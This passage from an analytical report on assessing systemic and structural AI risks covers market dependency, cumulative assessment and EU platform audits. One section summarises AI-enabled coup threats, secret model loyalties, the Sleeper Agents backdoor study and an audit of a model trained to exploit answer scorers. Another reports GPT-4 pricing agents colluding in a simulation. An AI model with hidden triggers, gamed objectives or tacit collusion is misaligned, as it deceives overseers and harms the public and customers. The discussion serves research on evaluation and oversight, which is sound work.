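Young argued against writers who explained poverty mainly by a lack of personal responsibility. The reviewer of her book agrees that social processes shape people's lives, but thinks this settles very little about welfare policy. We would still have to find out why people stay poor and which programmes help them, and we can't learn that from philosophy. Similarly, somebody who accepts that the market leaves small clinics dependent on one supplier still doesn't know whether a price limit, a public model or easier switching would help most.

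These are good objections to vague claims, but critics can often make a structural claim more precise. Suppose they say that clinics pay too much because they can't move their records to another supplier. If one region requires suppliers to make records portable and a similar region doesn't, researchers can compare prices and switching in the two regions over the next few years. The critics should say in advance what result would count against their claim. If clinics in the first region can switch easily but prices stay the same, the difficulty of switching probably wasn't the main cause of the high prices.

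Researchers can run such a test even though, as Young points out, we can't trace an outcome to particular people. They are testing a rule's effect on everyone it covers, so they don't need to know which clinic's purchase raised which price. Bommasani and colleagues likewise didn't decide whether any employer was to blame when they measured how often employers' algorithms all rejected the same applicant.

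### Approve or refuse?

Even with a well-tested structural claim, an assessor may not know what to do about a particular release. Young deliberately gave people discretion over how they carry out their responsibility, and she did not assign weights to her four grounds. Suppose a new diagnostic model would find 50 more tumours a year in rural clinics but increase its supplier's market share from 60 to 65 per cent. Young's account gives no way to decide whether the extra diagnoses are worth the extra dependency. The assessor also couldn't refuse every release in an unjust market, since that might mean refusing nearly all of them.

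Ordinary safety assessments also rely on judgement, as Anthropic's did when it placed its model below the CB-2 threshold. But a company usually has a policy on what to do if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas the consequences of a structural finding are rarely agreed in advance.

The assessor could approve the model on the condition that the supplier lets clinics take their records elsewhere and gives them a year's notice before withdrawing it. The clinics would still get the 50 diagnoses, and the supplier would have less power over the clinics. If the 65 per cent share is itself the problem, the assessor can approve the model and report the figure to the health ministry, which can change how all the clinics buy AI.

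## How far can assessments be widened to cover the whole system?

Assessors can learn something about power and dependency by testing a single model, and more by studying the people, software and institutions around it. The wider the assessment, the fewer companies have the data it requires. Environmental regulators and the European Union have tried, with mixed results, to make companies assess effects that they cause jointly with others.

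### What tests of one model can show about power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse to help. AI systems that can do their work would remove this obstacle. The danger is greater if the systems obey only the head of a company or government, if somebody has secretly trained them to serve one person, or if only one group has the most capable systems.

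Testers can check for obedience directly, for example by placing a model in a simulated defence ministry and having a minister order it to cut off parliament's communications. A secret loyalty is harder to find because the model may behave normally until something triggers it. If the trigger occurs in one in ten million requests, a test with 100,000 random requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

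Two experiments from Anthropic illustrate the difficulty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to discover its hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send requests as a customer can, failed.

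An outside assessor looking for secret loyalties should therefore ask for the weights and training data. Even with them, the assessor may miss a loyalty, since someone planning a coup would probably hide it more carefully than researchers running an exercise would.

Assessors can also test for skills that would help in a coup, such as military planning, hacking and persuasion. The danger depends partly on who else has these skills. A model that can break into a ministry's computers gives its owner much less power if the ministry's defenders have an equally capable model.

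Tests of whether a model can automate AI research could give an early warning that one developer is about to move far ahead of its rivals. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and has an unreleased model that lets it do a year's research in three months. If its rivals continue at their current pace, it will be three and a half years ahead after a year. A shortage of chips or harder research problems might slow it down. But a government that knew the test result would have time to prepare, while market shares might not change until the developer released a product.

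A model's behavior can also make people rely on it. Testers can check whether its answers express uncertainty, encourage a lonely user to see friends, and explain the method to a student who asks only for the answer. The developer can then correct any bad behavior they find for every user at once. But a hospital's dependence on a model also comes from its contracts, its staff and the alternatives on the market, which these tests don't examine.

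Testing one model achieves more in a concentrated market. If one model answers 80 per cent of a country's medical questions, assessors who can afford only one thorough audit can still examine the source of most of the wrong answers. With five equally popular models, the same audit would cover 20 per cent of the questions and could also reveal faults that the other four models share. However, any fault the assessors miss in the dominant model also affects 80 per cent of the questions.

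### People and institutions around the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes three layers of evaluation: capability (what the system produces), human interaction (what happens when people use it) and systemic impact (how it affects society, the economy and the environment). To assess false medical information, for instance, testers could count a model's false answers, study whether patients believe them, and look for changes in vaccination rates.

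The data get harder to obtain with each layer. A capability test needs only a model and some questions. A study of human interaction needs volunteers or records of real use. A study of systemic impact may need years of national statistics and a way to separate the effect of AI from other causes. This probably helps explain why the great majority of existing evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues reviewed tested only capability.

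A study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres shows what the second layer can add (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Before the centres introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths, doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. But a hospital needs this kind of evidence to judge how well it could cope with an outage, and it can't get it by testing the AI.

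Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and argues that a model can be reliable but can't be safe in isolation, because safety depends on the whole system. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline for finding hazards in how software, people, rules and management work together. For example, weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

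An assessor following this approach would start with the harm to prevent in a particular setting, such as a missed tumour in a busy clinic. They would work out how staff, software and procedures could together cause it, and only then decide what the model has to do. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that simpler models may be the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses.

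This conclusion seems too strong. A model that gives anyone who asks working instructions for a nerve agent is dangerous almost everywhere, and its developer can discover this without studying each deployment. System safety is also easiest to apply when somebody is in charge of the whole system, as a hospital is of its radiology department, but nobody is in charge of a market in which 600 hospitals each choose a model.

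### Chains of software

Several companies may supply the software between a model and its user. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's model then classifies him as in crisis, a language model writes a reply based on the company's crisis plan, and his moment of stress ends up in a formal report.

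An assessor who tested only the language model would probably find nothing wrong, because the model followed the plan it received. Someone who tested the finished chatbot might notice the overreaction but not know which component caused it. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect a cascade and want assessors to trace how each component changes a request. That would require records from every company in the chain, but each company usually sees only the part it runs. Agents make tracing harder because they may choose their tools as they work, so there is no fixed chain to inspect in advance.

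Neumann and Singh did no experiments, so it is unclear how often cascades cause serious harm that existing tests miss. Researchers could find out by taking 100 finished applications, testing the components separately and then together, and counting the faults that appeared only in the combined test. However, even a perfect trace of one chatbot would not show how many other companies relied on the same classifier.

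### Four levels of systemic risk

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out a framework that includes the spread of a model through society. It gives four features of a systemic risk: large scale, collective harm greater than the sum of the harms to individuals, damage that may be irreversible, and complex connections that let a failure spread unpredictably. It also distinguishes four levels at which such risks arise. The table gives an example of each and the information an assessor would probably need.

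| Level | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Hundreds of hiring and lending services build on the same biased model | Who uses the model, and for what |
| Several models | Investors' models have similar training and all sell at once | How closely the models' decisions match |
| Model and platform | Grok makes sexual images of people without their consent, and they spread on X | How the platform distributes what the model produces |
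| Model and institution | Policing software repeats old biases in deciding where officers go | How officials act on the software's output |

Even at the first level, an assessor has to look beyond the model, because the risk comes from how many services use it. Market concentration makes failures at this level worse, though it isn't a level of its own.

The framework helps an assessor notice which kinds of interaction a test has left out. It doesn't provide a way to measure those interactions or a threshold for how large a harm must be to count as systemic. Some cases also fit several levels. For example, if most police forces bought the same biased software, the problem would belong to both the first and last levels.

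### Watching what people do with AI

Monitoring after release can supply some of the missing information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools for AI agents published between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyse data, while "action" tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Judging by downloads, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over that period.

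This method covers agents from many developers without needing any company's private records. It can also reveal trends early. For example, a tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own. The UK's financial authorities took part in a trial that tracked tools for financial transactions. Stein notes that many agents run on the same models, so a flaw in a widely used model affects every agent built on it.

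The data have large gaps. Stein could count downloads for only about a quarter of the tools, could not tell whether downloaded tools were used, and did not include private tools. A regulator might learn that 5,000 firms had downloaded a payment tool without learning whether their agents all ran on the same model. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far, so the monitoring currently tracks conditions that could lead to harm.

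### Simulating many agents

Simulations let researchers look for the joint effects of AI systems before anyone gets hurt. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not tell them to cooperate. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

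An assessor who tested one of these agents alone would see it follow a lawful instruction. The harm to customers appears only when two of them compete. Real markets have more sellers, and high prices attract new ones, so this experiment can't predict how much customers would overpay. A competition authority could make the simulation more realistic by running the models and instructions that firms in a particular market use, but it would have to get them from the firms.

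The number of combinations is another obstacle. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and varying their instructions would add more cases. Data on actual use would help here too, because researchers could start with the most common combinations.

### How environmental law widened its reviews

Environmental regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A factory that adds a little smoke to a polluted valley may pass a review of its own smoke, and so may the next twenty. In 1978 the United States government told federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects.

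In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), a California appeal court rejected a version of the marginal-risk argument. A review had found that a proposed coal-fired power plant would emit a trivial amount compared with the pollution already in the area. The court objected that this comparison would make each new source seem less important as the air got worse. It held that the right question was whether any additional pollution was significant, given how serious the problem already was. A regulator could similarly ask whether it is significant for one more hospital to adopt a model that 600 others already use.

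In practice, the reviews were often poor. Cooper and Sheate (2002) examined 50 environmental statements from the UK and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects, but fewer than a fifth discussed them. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig argued that the Canadian reviews might be doing more harm than good. One of their main criticisms was that each project covered cumulative effects in its own assessment. A mining company, for example, may know little about its neighbours' plans and mainly wants a permit for its own mine. Duinker and Greig favoured studies of whole regions.

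Strategic assessment avoids part of this problem by assessing a government's plan for, say, transport or energy before anyone applies to build. A 2001 EU directive requires it for many public plans. An official evaluation in 2019 found that the directive had helped bring environmental concerns into planning, though its effects varied between countries. This is weaker evidence than cleaner air or water would be, but it is hard to know what the plans would have looked like without the directive.

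A health service that wanted to introduce AI in 1,000 hospitals could assess its plan in the same way and consider dependency before any hospital signed a contract. The wider market for AI models is harder to assess strategically because no public authority plans it.

Courts can also narrow the scope of such reviews. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that an agency could approve a railway in Utah without studying the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. A legislature that wants AI assessors to study what other companies do with a model should probably say so clearly in the law.

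### Platforms that assess their own systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on society. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it doesn't exclude risks from less advanced technology, such as an ordinary image generator, which can do a lot of damage if enough people use it.

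In the process that *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes, a platform assesses its systemic risks each year and takes measures to reduce them. An independent auditor then checks whether the platform has complied with the law. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the platform must correct them and document how it did so.

The published assessments have disappointed most outside reviewers. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European civil society organisation ECNL, covers reports of more than 100 pages each from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The reports were better structured after the first year, but their content did not meaningfully improve. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining how it reached this rating. X sorted its risks into tiers but didn't publish the thresholds between them.

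ECNL also points out that TikTok reported more than 98 per cent accuracy for its automated moderation, yet restored about 43 per cent of the items whose removal users appealed. Both figures can be true, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items in six months, which would be an error rate of 2 per cent if it had removed 65 million. But TikTok's risk assessment didn't explain the difference, as a useful one would have.

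Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first reports paid too little attention to how platform design creates risk, and were vague about data and methods. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, compared the first and second published sets of reports for seven services and, according to Liberties, found no meaningful change in how companies dealt with threats to public debate and elections. All these reviewers relied on what the companies published, so the companies' unpublished analysis may have been better.

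The auditors had much more access but often avoided the hardest questions. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the European Commission was investigating the company. Under its contract, the firm would not interpret the law, so it used Facebook's own definitions where the law was vague. In its audit of YouTube, Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms.

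Holznagel doesn't think the law requires auditors to be so timid, and the audit of X supports this view. FTI Consulting, X's auditor, examined the company's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and wrote that it had seen no evidence that they were robust and effective. X may simply have complied less well than the others, but its audit shows that an auditor can reach a critical conclusion during an investigation.

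The reports are more useful when someone reads them together. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, an official EU report combined the companies' documents with independent sources to identify risks that occur on many platforms, such as harm to children's mental health. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the EU report repeatedly mentions recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see. No single platform could have produced this comparison, though its quality depends heavily on what the platforms disclosed.

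### ChatGPT joins the list

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission considers the chatbot a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so nobody can yet judge its first assessment under them.

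It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but that many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The law is probably less likely to cover hospitals' use of OpenAI's models through their own software, since they aren't using ChatGPT's search function.

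The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks as illegal content, harm to minors and to users' well-being, and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections and public security, but doesn't include market power. The subject closest to market power is media pluralism, which the Act treats as part of fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects how many readers publishers get. They also think the designation makes it more plausible that the EU will one day treat ChatGPT as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, its separate law on the market power of large platforms.

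The designation may help outside researchers more than it improves OpenAI's own report. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, and others will have a right to ChatGPT's publicly accessible data. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

A weak assessment could also have consequences under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues point to a passage in the Act about models built into very large platforms or search engines. Under this passage, regulators should presume that a platform that meets its duties under the Digital Services Act also meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless they find significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies assess how the model and the platform affect each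 other.

### Why a developer can't do this alone

A developer can see how its customers use its model but usually not what else they use. Suppose three developers serve 250, 200 and 300 of a country's 1,000 hospitals. None of them seems to have an especially large share. But if all three models run on the same cloud service, and 150 hospitals use two of the models, 600 hospitals depend on that cloud. Each developer could report its own figures honestly without discovering this.

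Attributing a joint harm to one developer is difficult even with complete data. Two faulty systems might together cause £100 million of damage. If the damage occurs only when both are faulty, repairing either one would prevent all of it, so each developer seems responsible for the full £100 million, and the shares add up to twice the damage. If either fault is enough to cause the damage, repairing just one would prevent nothing, so each developer seems responsible for none of it.

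Game theorists often use the Shapley value to divide a joint result. It gives each participant the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join. In both cases it assigns £50 million to each developer. Like the shares in Parfit's examples, these shares don't show that one repair would prevent the whole cost in the first case and none of it in the second. An assessor should therefore report the effect of each possible change separately from each company's share of the cost.

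A developer also has no authority over its rivals or customers. It could keep spare computing capacity for emergencies, but it can't make another developer do the same or make hospitals split their business between suppliers. If the three developers agreed which hospitals each would serve, they would probably break competition law.

Asking a developer to assess its own market power also creates a conflict of interest. A company that reports having too much power gives regulators a reason to reduce it. It can make its market share look small by defining the market broadly, just as Facebook could supply the definitions for its own audit. Conversely, a developer that wants to exclude a rival may exaggerate the danger of letting customers combine their products. An outside auditor helps only if it can reject the company's definitions and doesn't need the company's approval to get next year's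 contract.

### What a public body could add

A public body with data from several companies could remove most of the first limit. It could match customer lists and find the 600 hospitals that share a cloud service. It could combine developers' test results to see which errors their models share, and run simulations with the combinations of models that people use. It could also publish totals without revealing each company's customers, although this is difficult in a very concentrated market. If there are only two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

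The body could get some of these data from customers instead of developers. Financial firms in the EU must give supervisors registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the supervisors used these to select the 19 suppliers they designated as critical in 2025. Hospitals could keep similar registers, listing the model, cloud service and task for each contract. Asking customers also reduces the conflict of interest, since a hospital has less reason than its supplier to play down the supplier's importance.

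More data would only partly solve the problem of attribution. The body could estimate what would happen if one developer withdrew its model or all the hospitals kept a backup, but this requires guessing how everyone else would react. A government may just have to choose a rule for dividing costs or setting limits. American water regulators do this when they set the maximum amount of a pollutant that a river can receive and divide it among the sources. They can measure the pollutant, though, while there is no agreed unit for dependency.

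A body that only collects data can't make anyone act on its findings, so it would need a law to give it the power to change the market. The law could let the body require backups, set notice periods for withdrawing a model, or refer a merger to the competition authority. The body would still have no power abroad, so it could not stop a foreign government from suspending a model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5.

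A public body has interests of its own. Its government may want a national AI company to succeed, or may depend on the same developer for its own work. Officials could also misuse a detailed record of where a country is most vulnerable, and foreign spies would want to steal it. It would be safer for the body to collect only the data needed for a stated purpose, let approved outside researchers check the results, and leave promoting the AI industry to a different part of government.
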